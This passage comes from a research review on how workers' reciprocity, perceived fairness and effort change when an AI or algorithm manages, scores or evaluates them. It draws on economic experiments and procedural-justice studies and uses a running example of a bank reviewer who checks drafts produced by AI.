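Most of these decisions depend on what people expect the other side to do. Someone who thinks ChatGPT won't cooperate has a selfish reason not to cooperate either. Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than humans, although ChatGPT cooperated every time in both cooperation games. Such mistaken expectations could disappear with experience, but participants got no feedback between games. A reviewer who has worked under the same software for months knows much better than they did how it behaves.

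The money people returned in the trust game is a clearer measure of goodwill, because the person returning it moves last and doesn't have to guess what the other player will do. It fell by 8 percent, far less than the drop among Abraham and Krcal's passed-over workers. Even this smaller drop may not reflect weaker reciprocity, because Dvorak and colleagues' index of how strongly people responded to the other side's intentions was almost the same for ChatGPT (0.62) as for humans (0.63). Participants said they cared less about an equal outcome when the AI decided for the other person, which would also explain why they returned less.

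Two results from Dvorak and colleagues' experiment count against the idea that people take offence when a partner chooses to delegate to ChatGPT. In one version of the experiment, ChatGPT took over at random half of the time, and in another the partner decided whether to hand over. If choosing to delegate caused offence, people should have been less generous after a deliberate handover than after a random one. The index of prosocial behaviour was 0.53 after deliberate delegation and 0.55 after a random takeover, which is not a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Participants also rated open delegation as slightly more appropriate than inappropriate.

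A second measure in the same data, of how much participants' decisions contributed to payoffs, is a little less reassuring. When chance determined who decided, the score was 0.69 towards humans and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. When partners could choose whether to delegate, it was 0.71 towards those who decided for themselves and 0.63 towards those who delegated. The gap doubled, partly because participants scored higher towards partners who had kept the decision. This fits Burdin, Halliday and Landini's finding that people reward a choice they can credit to someone, but whether the gap grew was not one of Dvorak and colleagues' main tests.

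In another version, participants could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT had decided. They expected others to delegate often, but still behaved much as they did towards humans, with a score of 0.71. Partners delegated in 41 percent of cases when nobody could see it, compared with 38 percent when others could.

A manager could therefore be tempted to sign feedback that software wrote. A reviewer who suspected this might still give the manager the benefit of the doubt, at least for a while. But this experiment consisted of single encounters, while a reviewer reads such feedback after every shift. In four of the five games, independent raters identified ChatGPT's decisions more often than chance once they also saw its written justifications. Newer models may be harder to detect than the early version in this experiment.

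Dvorak and colleagues describe their results as an extension of algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid decisions made by algorithms. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020, Irlenbusch (2026) concludes that the evidence challenges such simple accounts. The ChatGPT games are an example, since the same people who treated ChatGPT worse delegated about four in ten of their own decisions to it.

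### Targets set by a person or a coin flip

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's own experiment is closer to a job because the participants did some work. The 244 workers used a mouse to move sliders to the exact midpoint of a line, with up to 50 sliders to place in each 90-second round. Each worker had the same manager for five rounds, and each correctly placed slider earned 12 points, or 6 cents, for both of them.

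Before each round, either the manager or an algorithm acting for the manager decided whether to impose a minimum number of sliders, which was 4, 13 or 26 depending on the group. A worker who fell short earned nothing for that round, while the manager was still paid for every slider.

The algorithm was a coin flip, but workers heard only that an algorithm would decide on the manager's behalf, so they could imagine that it had assessed them. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to the word "algorithm" and to a manager who has no say, but not how they respond to software that really evaluates their work.

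In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's study, workers completed 2.4 more sliders per round, about 8 percent of the average, when a human manager set a minimum. A minimum set by the algorithm made no significant difference. The researchers had expected control to lower output, especially when it came from a human. The table shows output relative to workers for whom a human manager set no minimum, calculated from the study's regression over all five rounds.

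| Who decided | No minimum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 0 | +2.4 |
| Algorithm | +2.1 | +2.3 |

Workers who had to meet a minimum did equally well whether a human or an algorithm had imposed it. Those whom a human manager chose not to control did worst. This is the reverse of what Burdin, Halliday and Landini found, which would lead us to expect these workers to be grateful for the manager's trust.

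The table may overstate the figures in the algorithm's row. In a practice round before anyone had a manager, workers later assigned to the algorithm placed 23.6 sliders on average, and those later assigned to a human placed 21.8. The algorithm group therefore began with a chance lead of 1.7 sliders, and the main regression does not adjust for it. If that lead carried over in full, the figures in the algorithm's row would shrink to about +0.3 and +0.5. Workers under a minimum set by a human would then stand out for doing better than everyone else, and a human manager's restraint would no longer look harmful.

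Comparing workers within the same row avoids this problem. Workers given a minimum completed 2.4 more sliders than those without one when a human manager decided, and 0.2 more when the algorithm did. The difference between these gaps is only marginally significant (p = 0.058) and appears only when all five rounds are pooled. In their preregistered test, which used only the first round, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found no effect of either control or its source. Human managers also chose when to impose a minimum, so their choices could be related to something else that affected output, whereas the algorithm decided by coin flip.

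Even at face value, the result contradicts Falk and Kosfeld less than it seems to. In their experiment, workers gave up money to help the manager. In the slider task, a worker who punished the manager by placing fewer sliders also lost 6 cents for each one they skipped. Little of the effort in that task was therefore discretionary in the sense that matters for oversight. The result is better evidence about the reviewer's pace than about whether they would spend six minutes on a fee schedule.

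After the slider task, each worker could send part of 100 points to the manager in a trust game. Workers who had faced a minimum were more likely to send nothing. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling attribute this to human control in their abstract, but their tests found no difference between workers controlled by a human and those controlled by the algorithm. The evidence is weak because only 23 of the 240 workers in the analysis sent nothing, and control had no significant effect on the amount sent.

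If the effect is real, workers may have held their manager responsible for a decision the manager did not make. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, found something similar in investment decisions. People judged a decision largely by its outcome, whether a human agent had made it or left it to an algorithm. A team leader might then be blamed for a harsh quota set by software, and delegating the decision would not protect the leader's relationship with the workers.

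Workers' opinions of control did not match their behavior. Under human managers, they rated their motivation at 3.4 out of 5 with a minimum and 4.0 without one, but they placed more sliders with the minimum. Under the algorithm, they rated their motivation at about 3.8 either way. They also thought control was less benevolent when it came from a human than when it came from the algorithm. A survey alone would have made human control look more damaging than algorithmic control, but the slider counts suggest it was more productive.

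### Trust, distrust and indifference

Workers can infer from a human manager's decision whether the manager trusts them, but delegating the decision to a machine weakens signs of both trust and distrust. The strongest evidence that it weakens signs of distrust comes from Abraham and Krcal's experiment, where workers with a minor role did far more when chance had assigned it. Burdin, Halliday and Landini's experiment and the lending game show that it also weakens signs of trust, since people gave less in return for kind treatment when the person who benefited from their giving had not personally decided on that treatment. Which effect matters more depends on how managers treated workers before delegating, as in the simple model of kindness and effort.

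Workers may also take delegation itself as a sign that the manager doesn't care enough to decide. Borrowers in the lending game gave roughly this reason for not repaying. But lower repayment alone can't show that they felt insulted, because borrowers who only lacked gratitude would also repay less.

To separate the two, an experiment needs to compare decisions made by the manager, decisions passed to software by chance, and decisions the manager chooses to pass to software. A drop from the first to the second would show the effect of losing a human decision-maker, and any further drop in the third would show the effect of the manager's choice to delegate. Dvorak and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, and their payoff score falls from 0.69 to 0.65 and then to 0.63. The second drop is smaller, and it was not distinguishable from zero in their test of prosocial behaviour. Choosing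 to delegate therefore seems to add little offence in a brief encounter between strangers, though it could add more in a team where people have come to expect the manager's attention.

Perceived indifference might also explain why workers did so poorly in the slider task when human managers set them no target, if that result reflects more than a head start. A worker who gets no target may think that the manager trusts them, or that the manager isn't interested in the result. A target set by a person at least shows that someone wants the work done. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling offer a similar explanation for the algorithm's weaker effect, which they attribute to a possible lack of intention or social contact.

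Reviewers probably read more into some decisions than others. Few would look for kindness or contempt in the order in which drafts arrive, so software can set that order with little loss of goodwill. But a reviewer who has just reported an outdated fee has done something for the bank and is waiting to see whether anyone noticed. If the bank wants more such reports, how to reply is a bad decision to hand to software, although none of these experiments tested a response to a report.

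## Procedural justice and the perceived fairness of AI decisions

The reviewer who looked up the fee fell eight drafts behind, so the software will probably give them a low score for the shift. If the score costs them a bonus, they may resent both losing the money and how the score was decided, because nobody asked them why they were slow. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, rather than of its outcome. People often, but not always, think software makes decisions less fairly than a human manager does. It is harder to show that workers who feel this way put in less effort.

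### Having a say, and Leventhal's six criteria

Psychologists began to study procedural justice in the 1970s by comparing ways of settling disputes. As Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) recount, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and their students found that people think a procedure is fairer when it lets them express their views and argue their case, even if they get a poor result. Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the process, meaning the chance to present evidence, from control over the final decision. According to Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice* (1988), later studies found that control over the process mattered more, or was the only kind that mattered. An employer might therefore make scores seem fairer by listening to reviewers, without letting them set their own scores.

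The studies by Lind and colleagues suggest that people value being heard largely because they infer from it their standing with whoever is in charge. If so, collecting a reviewer's explanation in a text box may do little good unless the reviewer believes that a person will read it.

In 1980 another psychologist, Leventhal, proposed six criteria for a fair procedure. He had decisions by people in mind, but *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) applies them to algorithms. The table gives the criteria as Tyler defines them and a guess at how well the bank's AI manager would meet each one.

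| Criterion | What it requires | The bank's AI manager |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | Probably better than a human, unless the bank keeps changing the software |
| Absence of bias | No favouritism or other outside influence | Has no friends on the team, but may have learned biases from its data |
| Accuracy | Decisions of high quality | Exact about speed, but takes no account of second looks |
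| Correctability | A way to correct unfair or mistaken decisions | Poor, since no person reads the scores |
| Representation | A part in the decision for those it affects | Poor, since reviewers have no say |
| Ethicality | Agreement with general standards of fairness and morality | Disputed, since some people find it demeaning for a machine to judge them |

Later researchers added respectful treatment and honest, adequate explanation to the criteria for procedural justice. An AI manager can be polite every time. It can also explain every score in full, which few team leaders have time to do. Workers may still doubt that the politeness means anything.

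The bank could improve on the two poor results by letting reviewers appeal to someone who can change a score, though appeals would take up some of the time that the software saves. The criteria can also conflict. Tyler gives the example of criminal sentencing, where judges who fit the punishment to each offender have to give different sentences for the same crime. Similarly, the bank can't make allowances for the six minutes spent on the fee schedule and also hold every shift to the same standard of speed.

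How fair an AI manager seems overall depends on which criteria people care about most. Tyler cites four studies in which consistency counted most, which would favour software. But in his own telephone interviews with 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, seven other things contributed independently to whether people thought the authorities had acted fairly: the authorities' motivation to be fair, honesty, ethical conduct, the chance to be heard, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and lack of bias. It is hard to say what honesty or a motivation to be fair would mean for a scoring program. A police stop is very different from a productivity score, but consistency, software's clearest advantage, may matter less than the earlier studies suggest.

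### Theft after a pay cut

In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, Greenberg (1990) studied what workers did after their employer explained a pay cut well or badly. An American manufacturer had lost two large contracts and, to avoid layoffs, cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two plants. At one, the president spent about 90 minutes with the workers, showed charts of the company's finances, expressed regret and answered questions for an hour. At the other, a vice president announced the cut in about 15 minutes, gave the lost contracts as the reason without apologising, and offered to take one or two questions before catching a plane. A third plant kept its normal pay.

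Every week, staff from headquarters who did not know Greenberg's hypotheses measured each plant's unexplained inventory losses. During the ten-week pay cut, losses were 8.9 percent at the plant with the brief announcement, 5.7 percent at the plant with the full explanation and 3.7 percent at the plant with normal pay. Losses did not differ significantly between the plants before or after the cut. Twelve of the 52 workers at the plant with the brief announcement resigned during the cut, compared with one at the plant with the full explanation.

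Greenberg randomly chose which of the two plants would get the full explanation, but with only one plant per explanation, some other difference between them could account for the result. The two announcements also differed in length, detail, remorse and the speaker's rank, so we can't tell which of these mattered. He collected no data on job performance, so the study can't show whether anyone worked less hard. Other research supports the effect on retaliation. QIC-WD's overview *Organizational Justice* quotes a finding by Shaw, Wild and Colquitt that employees are 43 percent less likely to retaliate after a decision if they get an adequate explanation.

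An AI manager could easily give the detail that the vice president left out. But Greenberg says an explanation works only if people think it is honest and genuine, and workers may not believe that software regrets anything. The president could also tell the workers that everyone at the plant, including the president, was taking the same cut.

### Fairness and performance across many workplaces

Surveys cover far more workplaces than the three plants Greenberg studied. *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of 493 samples. It covers how well people did their assigned duties and helpful behaviour that employers can't easily require or reward, such as assisting colleagues. The helpful behaviour is closer to discretionary effort. The table shows average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

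| What workers rated as fair | Performance of duties | Helpful behaviour nobody requires |
|---|---|---|
| How decisions are made | .19 | .23 |
| The outcomes | .19 | .17 |
| Respectful treatment | .13 | .32 |
| Explanations | .13 | .30 |

These relationships are fairly weak. If both ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of .19 means that about 56 percent of workers who see their procedures as fairer than average also perform better than average, compared with 44 percent of the rest. Their strength also varies a lot between settings. After correcting for measurement error, Colquitt and colleagues estimate that the correlation between fair procedures and performance lies between −.01 and .49 in 80 percent of cases. For helpful behaviour, the range is .07 to .54.

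Earlier reviews broadly agree. *The Role of Justice in Organizations* (2001), which covers 190 samples, also found that job performance was related mainly to procedural justice. *Justice at the millennium*, a review of 183 studies that Colquitt also led, found a stronger relationship with performance than the 2013 review did.

Respect and explanation are more strongly associated with helpful behaviour than with the performance of duties. This suggests that if a bank's software treated staff curtly, they would cut back more on giving drafts a second look than on clearing them. But the figures for respect and explanation are each based on only 8 to 13 samples, and helping a colleague is different from checking a fee.

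Correlations like these can't show that unfair procedures make people work less. Managers may be more considerate towards their best workers, so that good work leads to fair treatment. Cheerful people may both rate procedures generously and help more. A manager who runs fair procedures is probably also good at other parts of the job. The studies also date from before employers could hand much of this work to AI, so they essentially compare fairer human managers with less fair ones.

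Colquitt and colleagues found that the links between fairness and workers' performance and helpful behaviour seemed to run through workers' trust, commitment to the organisation, sense that it supported them, and relationship with their supervisor. Workers have little relationship with a scoring program, so its fairness may motivate them less. They might still give their employer some credit for a fair program, because the fairness of an organisation's procedures predicted performance nearly as well as the fairness of a supervisor's (.17 compared with .20).

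### Why algorithms seem unfair

Researchers usually study perceptions of AI managers by asking people to rate short scenarios. The ratings depend heavily on the task. In September 2016, 228 Americans read about a decision by either a human manager or an algorithm and rated its fairness from 1 to 7. When the decision was which machine part a factory worker should check, the human manager got 6.2 and the algorithm 5.9. The ratings were also close for scheduling shifts in a coffee shop, at 4.0 for the human and 3.6 for the algorithm. But when the task was to evaluate a customer service worker from recorded calls, the human manager got 6.1 and the algorithm only 3.4. Participants doubted that an algorithm could judge tone of voice or make allowances for a bad day. Some of those doubts are out of date, because AI systems have become much better at interpreting speech since 2016.

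Newman, Fast and Harmon argue in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020) that people expect algorithms to reduce them to numbers and ignore context. In their first experiment, 199 online participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half of its workforce, and that either its managers or an algorithm had chosen the people. They rated the process 4.9 out of 7 for fairness when managers had decided and 4.2 when the algorithm had. Participants assumed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, and just as many hard numbers, such as hours worked, but that it gave less weight to leadership, attitude and potential. The bank's reviewer could reasonably make a similar complaint, because the software does leave out the reason for the delay.

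The gap was much smaller among people who read about a process that might affect their own jobs. Newman and colleagues described a new way of deciding on promotions, layoffs and pay to 1,654 employees of a private university who knew that changes in personnel practices were coming. Employees who read about an algorithm gave it an average rating of 3.35, and those who read about a human team gave it 3.52. The difference was 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 in the online experiment. In a randomly chosen pair with one employee from each group, the one who read about the human team would give the higher rating only about 53 percent of the time.

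The employees' ratings depended slightly more on what the process measured than on who ran it. They rated processes that emphasised numbers such as hours worked at 3.30 and those that emphasised qualities such as leadership at 3.58. A team leader who counted only drafts would therefore face much the same objection as the software.

A small human role does not appear to make algorithmic decisions seem much fairer. In another of their experiments, 189 people read about how a company set its annual bonuses. The process seemed less fair when an algorithm set the bonuses than when human staff did, even when staff could adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10 percent. It seemed much less unfair when staff made the decision themselves but could consult an algorithm. Pan (2025), in *The Role of AI in Performance Appraisal*, similarly found that employees' satisfaction with an appraisal depended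 on who held the power to decide. An appeal may therefore do little to make an appraisal seem fair if the team leader who hears it can only slightly change the reviewer's score.

### When AI seems fairer

In scenario studies, participants compare the algorithm with an imagined manager, who may be better than the managers they have had. Qin, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a field experiment in which either AI or human managers evaluated employees' work. The employees thought the AI was fairer and more accurate than the average human manager. The evaluations were structured and used a lot of data, and people object least to algorithms in this kind of task. Scoring a reviewer's speed and agreement with reference answers is a similar task, unlike judging whether a second look was worthwhile.

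According to the University of New Hampshire's *AI vs Human* (2025), people who expect bias in their evaluations tend to trust AI more, because they think personal values influence it less. Employees were also more likely to consider quitting after a biased negative review from a human than after one from AI. A reviewer who thinks the team leader has favourites might welcome the software.

Fairness ratings also depend on whether people get what they want. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) put 556 Americans into teams of three under a manager presented as either human or AI. The manager supposedly picked the best player for a bonus of 50 pence, but the choice was actually random. Although the procedure was the same for everyone, participants who won the bonus rated their manager as fairer than they had expected, and those who lost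 generally rated the manager as less fair, whether they had been told it was human or AI.

Among participants who missed the bonus, those who thought they had contributed more than their teammates gave lower fairness ratings. Participants rated their own and their teammates' contributions from 0 to 10. For each point by which women rated themselves above their teammates' average, their fairness rating was 0.75 points lower under a human manager and 0.44 points lower under an AI. For men, it was 0.38 points lower under a human and 0.44 points lower under an AI. So women seemed to blame an AI less than a human for a missed bonus, but men did not. Ratings from those who missed the bonus also fell furthest when the AI manager had a female label, although the label had no bearing on how it chose.

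### From seeming unfair to working less

Many arguments against AI managers assume that if they seem less fair, people will work less hard under them. The survey correlation between fair procedures and performance is .19, and the university employees rated the algorithm 0.11 standard deviations lower on fairness. If the correlation were entirely due to fairness causing performance, performance would fall by 0.11 × 0.19, or about 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 36,000 workers in each group to detect that drop by the usual statistical standards. With the larger fairness gap of 0.50 from the online participants, the drop would be about 0.1 standard deviations, and the experiment would need about 1,700 workers in each group. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's slider experiment had 244 workers in total.

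This calculation uses averages, and a reviewer who loses a bonus to a crude score will feel more strongly than someone reading about a proposed policy. But observed behaviour doesn't closely follow fairness ratings either. At the plant where Greenberg had the pay cut fully explained, workers rated their pay about as fair as they had before the cut, and about as fair as workers at the plant with normal pay rated theirs. More inventory still went missing there than at the plant with normal pay. In the slider experiment, too, workers' opinions of control did not match their output.

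The field experiment by Qin and colleagues gives stronger support to the idea that fairness matters. Employees evaluated by human managers performed worse than those evaluated by AI, and this gap shrank more with managers who seemed fair than with managers who seemed accurate. However, managers who seem fair may have other strengths that could explain the better performance. The result also favours AI management, since the AI seemed fairer than the average manager and employees performed better when it evaluated them.

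Perceived unfairness and low effort can occur together without one causing the other. Abel and colleagues' fundraising volunteers doubted the AI evaluator's accuracy as well as its fairness, and either doubt could have reduced their effort. A sense of unfairness can also redirect effort without reducing it. A reviewer who is convinced that only speed and agreement count may clear more drafts than before but stop taking second looks.

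The bank could therefore be badly misled if it used a fairness survey to measure how carefully its reviewers work. A reviewer who approves every draft unread will usually get a high score, and will probably call the software fair if they judge it by its results, as Cui and Yasseri's participants did. The reviewer who stopped to look up the fee has a much better reason to complain.

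## Experiments in which AI evaluates or manages the work

People's opinions of a procedure don't reliably predict how hard they will work under it, so observing their work is better evidence. In several experiments, researchers told some workers that an AI would evaluate or manage them and told others that a person would. The results range from a clear loss of effort to no difference. The participants wrote messages, captioned pictures, filled in questionnaires and played a video game, but none checked an AI system's output. The experiments therefore show whether effort falls, but provide only indirect evidence about whether a reviewer would miss more errors.

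### Fundraising messages

Abel and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They asked 2,280 Americans on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, to spend a few minutes helping an unnamed good cause. The 1,491 who agreed watched a short video about food shortages, then wrote fundraising messages for a food bank, knowing that either people or an AI would rate the messages. Some could earn up to a dollar based on performance, plus ten dollars if they wrote one of the 20 best messages.

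Volunteers with human raters and no performance pay wrote for 294 seconds on average. Performance pay added 42 seconds when people did the rating and about 26 when the AI did. Among volunteers with performance pay, those rated by the AI wrote for about 23 seconds less than those rated by people, a difference that is only marginally significant (p = 0.07 or 0.09, depending on the analysis). Among volunteers without performance pay, those rated by the AI wrote for 7 seconds less, which could easily be chance.

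The effect differed between more and less committed volunteers, a comparison that Abel and colleagues had planned in advance. Before the task, they asked volunteers how much the US government should prioritise food shortages over other social problems, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who answered above the median of 80 also donated 27 percent more of their bonus to the food bank, so the question seems to measure commitment to the cause. Among the less committed half, AI evaluation cut writing time by 36 seconds without performance pay and by 40 seconds with it, or 12 to 14 percent. It had no detectable effect on the more committed half. If anything, committed volunteers without performance pay wrote for about 21 seconds longer under AI evaluation, which is why the overall effect without performance pay is so small.

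Messages written in less time were not always worse. A separate group of human raters scored the messages out of 100. Without performance pay, messages from less committed volunteers scored 3.5 points lower when written for the AI. With performance pay, the quality was about the same, even though the volunteers spent 40 seconds less when writing for the AI.

Abel and colleagues also invited the volunteers to write hashtags for the campaign and told them they could skip this task, which makes it a closer measure of discretionary effort. Less committed volunteers without performance pay spent about 10 seconds (16 percent) less on the hashtags when an AI was evaluating them. Committed volunteers again showed no drop.

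It is hard to say whether the bank's reviewer resembles the more committed half of the volunteers or the less committed half. Even the less committed volunteers had chosen to help a charity, and few people care as much about complaint letters as about hunger. But someone who took the job to protect customers from a faulty AI system might still keep up their effort.

### How much does doubt explain?

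The volunteers rated the AI's ability to pick out effective messages about one point lower than that of human raters, on a ten-point scale. Abel and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in writing time remains between people who hold the same opinion of their evaluator. In this analysis, the gap between AI and human evaluation among less committed volunteers without performance pay was 41 seconds, and it fell to 31 seconds after adjustment for opinions of the evaluator's ability. Doubt about the AI's judgment therefore accounts for about a quarter of the lost time. Opinions about fairness and transparency account for less, and they no longer predicted writing time once the analysis included all three opinions.

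The quarter is a rough figure because nobody assigned these opinions at random. A single survey question measures doubt imprecisely, which tends to make doubt's share look too small. But volunteers who had written little may have called the AI a poor judge to excuse themselves, which would inflate the share.

Other results in the same experiment also suggest that doubt is only part of the explanation. Committed volunteers doubted the AI about as much as the others, but they didn't write less. People with a positive view of technology rated the AI's ability higher than sceptics did, yet among unpaid volunteers, AI evaluation cut their writing time more than it cut sceptics'. Doubt should also matter most when money depends on the rating, but the losses of 36 and 40 seconds are too similar to show this. Unpaid volunteers may have worried that the AI would pass over the best messages for the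 campaign, but then the people who cared most about food shortages should have been the most discouraged.

Abel and colleagues also tried to make the AI more acceptable. They truthfully told one unpaid group that the algorithm was instructed to be "human-like" and to judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable each message was. The volunteers understood this, since many more of them expected emotional language to score well. But they thought the AI no fairer and no better at its job, and they wrote for 16 seconds less than volunteers who were told only that an AI would rate them. That difference is not statistically significant, but it is no evidence that the description helped.

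Some of the remaining loss may come from how people feel about an organisation that uses AI this way. Abel and colleagues asked the human raters how a charity's use of AI to select its messages would affect their willingness to donate. Thirty percent said they would be less likely to donate, and 3 percent said more likely. Of that 30 percent, 40 percent complained of inauthenticity and 19 percent said it showed low effort by the charity. Borrowers in the lending game gave a similar reason for not repaying lenders who had delegated. But the volunteers' own donations were only 4.5 to 6 percent lower under AI evaluation, and the difference was not significant.

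### Criticism a week later

About a week after the writing task, 1,331 of the volunteers came back and learned whether their message had scored above or below the median. Abel and colleagues then asked them to write a campaign slogan, with no money at stake for anyone. Volunteers who had human raters and no performance pay in the first task spent an average of 66 seconds on the slogan.

Among unpaid volunteers with a below-median message, those rated by the AI spent 12.6 seconds less on the slogan than those rated by people. Abel and colleagues call this drop statistically significant, but the standard error in their table is 7.65 seconds, so the drop is not quite significant even at the 10 percent level. Among volunteers with an above-median message, those rated by the AI spent about 9.5 seconds more. The difference between these two effects, about 22 seconds, is significant at the 5 percent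 level.

So the volunteers seem to have reacted more strongly to a verdict from an AI than to the same verdict from people, the opposite of what we would expect if people dismissed criticism from a machine. The bank's reviewer, who gets a low score after looking up the fee, may be in a similar position to the criticised volunteers, except that the reviewer is scored after every shift.

### Longer captions in less time

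Writing time is an ambiguous measure of effort because people can write quickly without being lazy. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, measured how much people wrote as well as how long they took. They hired 208 Americans to caption 20 photographs of daily life, and told some that a graduate student would grade their captions and others that ChatGPT would. Captions were graded for being interesting, effortful and accurate, and each one that ranked in the top 30 percent for its photograph earned a dollar. Participants competed only against others with the same kind of evaluator, so it made no difference whether they expected ChatGPT to be lenient.

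People who wrote captions for ChatGPT wrote longer ones (251 characters compared with 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds compared with 94). Among captions of the same length, theirs were worse by 12 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, whether PhD students or an AI model graded them. Their captions were not necessarily worse overall, because the extra length may have made up for some of the lost quality.

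The ChatGPT group wrote 10 percent more in 10 percent less time, and the grading cost $11.67, compared with $6,480 for the graduate students. The quality of the group's work fell, which a bank that counted only output would have found harder to notice.

Participants who wrote for ChatGPT were also more likely to use outside tools (about 20 percent compared with 10), judging mainly by whether they pasted in text. Captions written with such help tended to be better, so tool use doesn't explain the lower quality, but it complicates experiments of this kind. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 AI models on eight standard real-effort tasks and found that the models could do most of them accurately at negligible cost. An online participant who finishes quickly may therefore have had a chatbot do the work. This could also explain some of the reduction in time spent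 in the fundraising experiment, but then we might expect the less committed volunteers' messages to have improved, and in the unpaid group they got worse.

### A bonus threshold fixed in advance

In *The impact of process automation on performance*, Strobel (2025) reports a large drop in effort under what she calls automation, but no software judged anyone's work. In this chosen-effort task, 254 workers recruited online each started with 120 points, worth $1.20, and decided how many to give up as effort. Each point a worker gave up earned their manager two points. Workers also received a 120-point bonus if their effort reached a threshold set by the manager. The experimenter paid the bonus, so the manager had no financial reason to withhold it.

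In the ordinary process, the manager saw the worker's effort and then set the threshold. In the "automated" process, the manager had to fix the threshold before seeing the effort, in the way that a programmer must give an algorithm its rules in advance. Each worker chose an effort level for both cases. For some workers the manager picked the process, and for others chance did. The averages, calculated from Strobel's regressions, were:

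| | Manager judges afterwards | Threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the manager picked the process | 63.4 | 50.4 |
| Effort, when chance picked the process | 60.0 | 51.5 |
| Threshold the worker expected, when the manager picked | 57.3 | 45.7 |
| Threshold the worker expected, when chance picked | 55.8 | 46.0 |

Effort was 13 points lower with a fixed threshold when the manager had picked the process and 8.5 points lower when it was picked at random. Effort did not differ significantly according to who had picked, although Strobel had predicted that workers would punish a manager who chose to automate. This result agrees with the ChatGPT games, in which delegation seemed to offend people little more when it was a choice.

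Workers considered the automated process, with its fixed threshold, about as fair as the ordinary one: 81 percent called the automated process fair and 84 percent said so of the ordinary one. They were also about equally confident of getting the bonus. But they expected a lower threshold under the automated process, and the difference was almost the same size as the drop in their effort. They appear to have worked less because they thought less was required. They were wrong, since the thresholds that managers set averaged 68 and did not differ significantly between the two processes. Strobel asked about expectations after workers had chosen their effort and did not pay them for accurate answers, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their choices.

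The main difficulty is that Strobel changed the timing of the decision, and a manager can fix a target in advance without any software. When a manager decides after seeing the result, the worker has a reason to make a good impression, because the manager might lower the standard. Any fixed target removes that reason. Some AI managers could preserve it, because a language model that reads the finished work can respond to things nobody planned for. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rigid targets than about AI. The bank's reviewer has a rigid target, and a team leader who enforced the same quota of 240 drafts without listening to explanations might get the same reaction.

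### Personality tests and pickaxes

In other experiments, workers seemed not to care whether a person or an algorithm managed them. In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) paid 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to fill in a 100-item personality test. Workers earned a $1.30 bonus if an evaluator judged that they had taken the test seriously. The evaluator was either a researcher or an algorithm. Both applied the same rules, which flagged workers for things such as giving nearly the same answer throughout or disagreeing with statements like "I can count from one to twenty-five".

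Under the algorithm, 63.9 percent of workers took the test seriously, compared with 64.3 percent under the researcher. Reported effort, enjoyment and sense of autonomy did not differ either. The next day, Dong and colleagues deliberately gave half of the returning workers the wrong verdict. Workers who had taken the test seriously and lost their bonus to this mistake felt unfairly treated, but no more so when it was attributed to the algorithm than to the researcher.

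Dong and colleagues contrast this with a survey of 488 people in the UK, in which 66 percent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. They argue that people who only imagine an AI manager overestimate how much they would mind having one. They may be right, but the survey and the experiment also involved different people and very different stakes.

This experiment's outcome is unusually relevant to oversight because it measures carelessness. About 36 percent of workers clicked through a personality test without reading it under either evaluator, much like a reviewer who approves drafts unread. However, the rules only detect people who pay almost no attention. They can't distinguish someone who read each question once from someone who thought hard about it, so they would miss a decline in rechecking.

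In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a more lifelike workplace in the video game Minecraft. In three rounds of ten minutes, 382 experienced players tried to make an iron pickaxe while a manager's character watched. The manager then rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and they earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. Some players had a human manager, some had a human manager advised by an AI, and the rest had one of two AI managers. One AI manager followed human-written rules about how quickly a player should progress towards the pickaxe, and the other had learned from people's ratings of recorded games.

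Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round and rated 46 percent of attempts as advanced, while the AI managers rated only 1 percent as advanced. The rule-based AI paid 18 cents, about 40 percent less, but its workers did not report significantly lower motivation or fairness than those with human managers. The other AI paid 11 cents, about 60 percent less, and its workers reported lower motivation and fairness.

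These results are less dramatic than a 40 percent pay cut suggests. Every worker also received $7.80 for taking part, so over three rounds the rule-based AI reduced their total earnings by about 33 cents, or 4 percent. Workers also could not know what a human manager would have paid them. They reported their own motivation by answering questions about enjoyment, effort, pressure and freedom of choice. Someone who reports being motivated may still work less, so the experiment is better evidence about morale than about effort.

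### Reactions to good and bad treatment

The Minecraft workers responded differently to human and AI managers in one respect. Under human managers, they thought the evaluation much fairer when it matched or exceeded their own opinion of their skill than when it fell short. Under the rule-based AI, this difference was less than half as large, with workers less upset by disappointing ratings and less pleased by flattering ones. The difference did not shrink detectably when a human delivered the ratings after receiving the same AI's advice, so the workers seem to have been reacting to whether a human or the AI delivered the rating.

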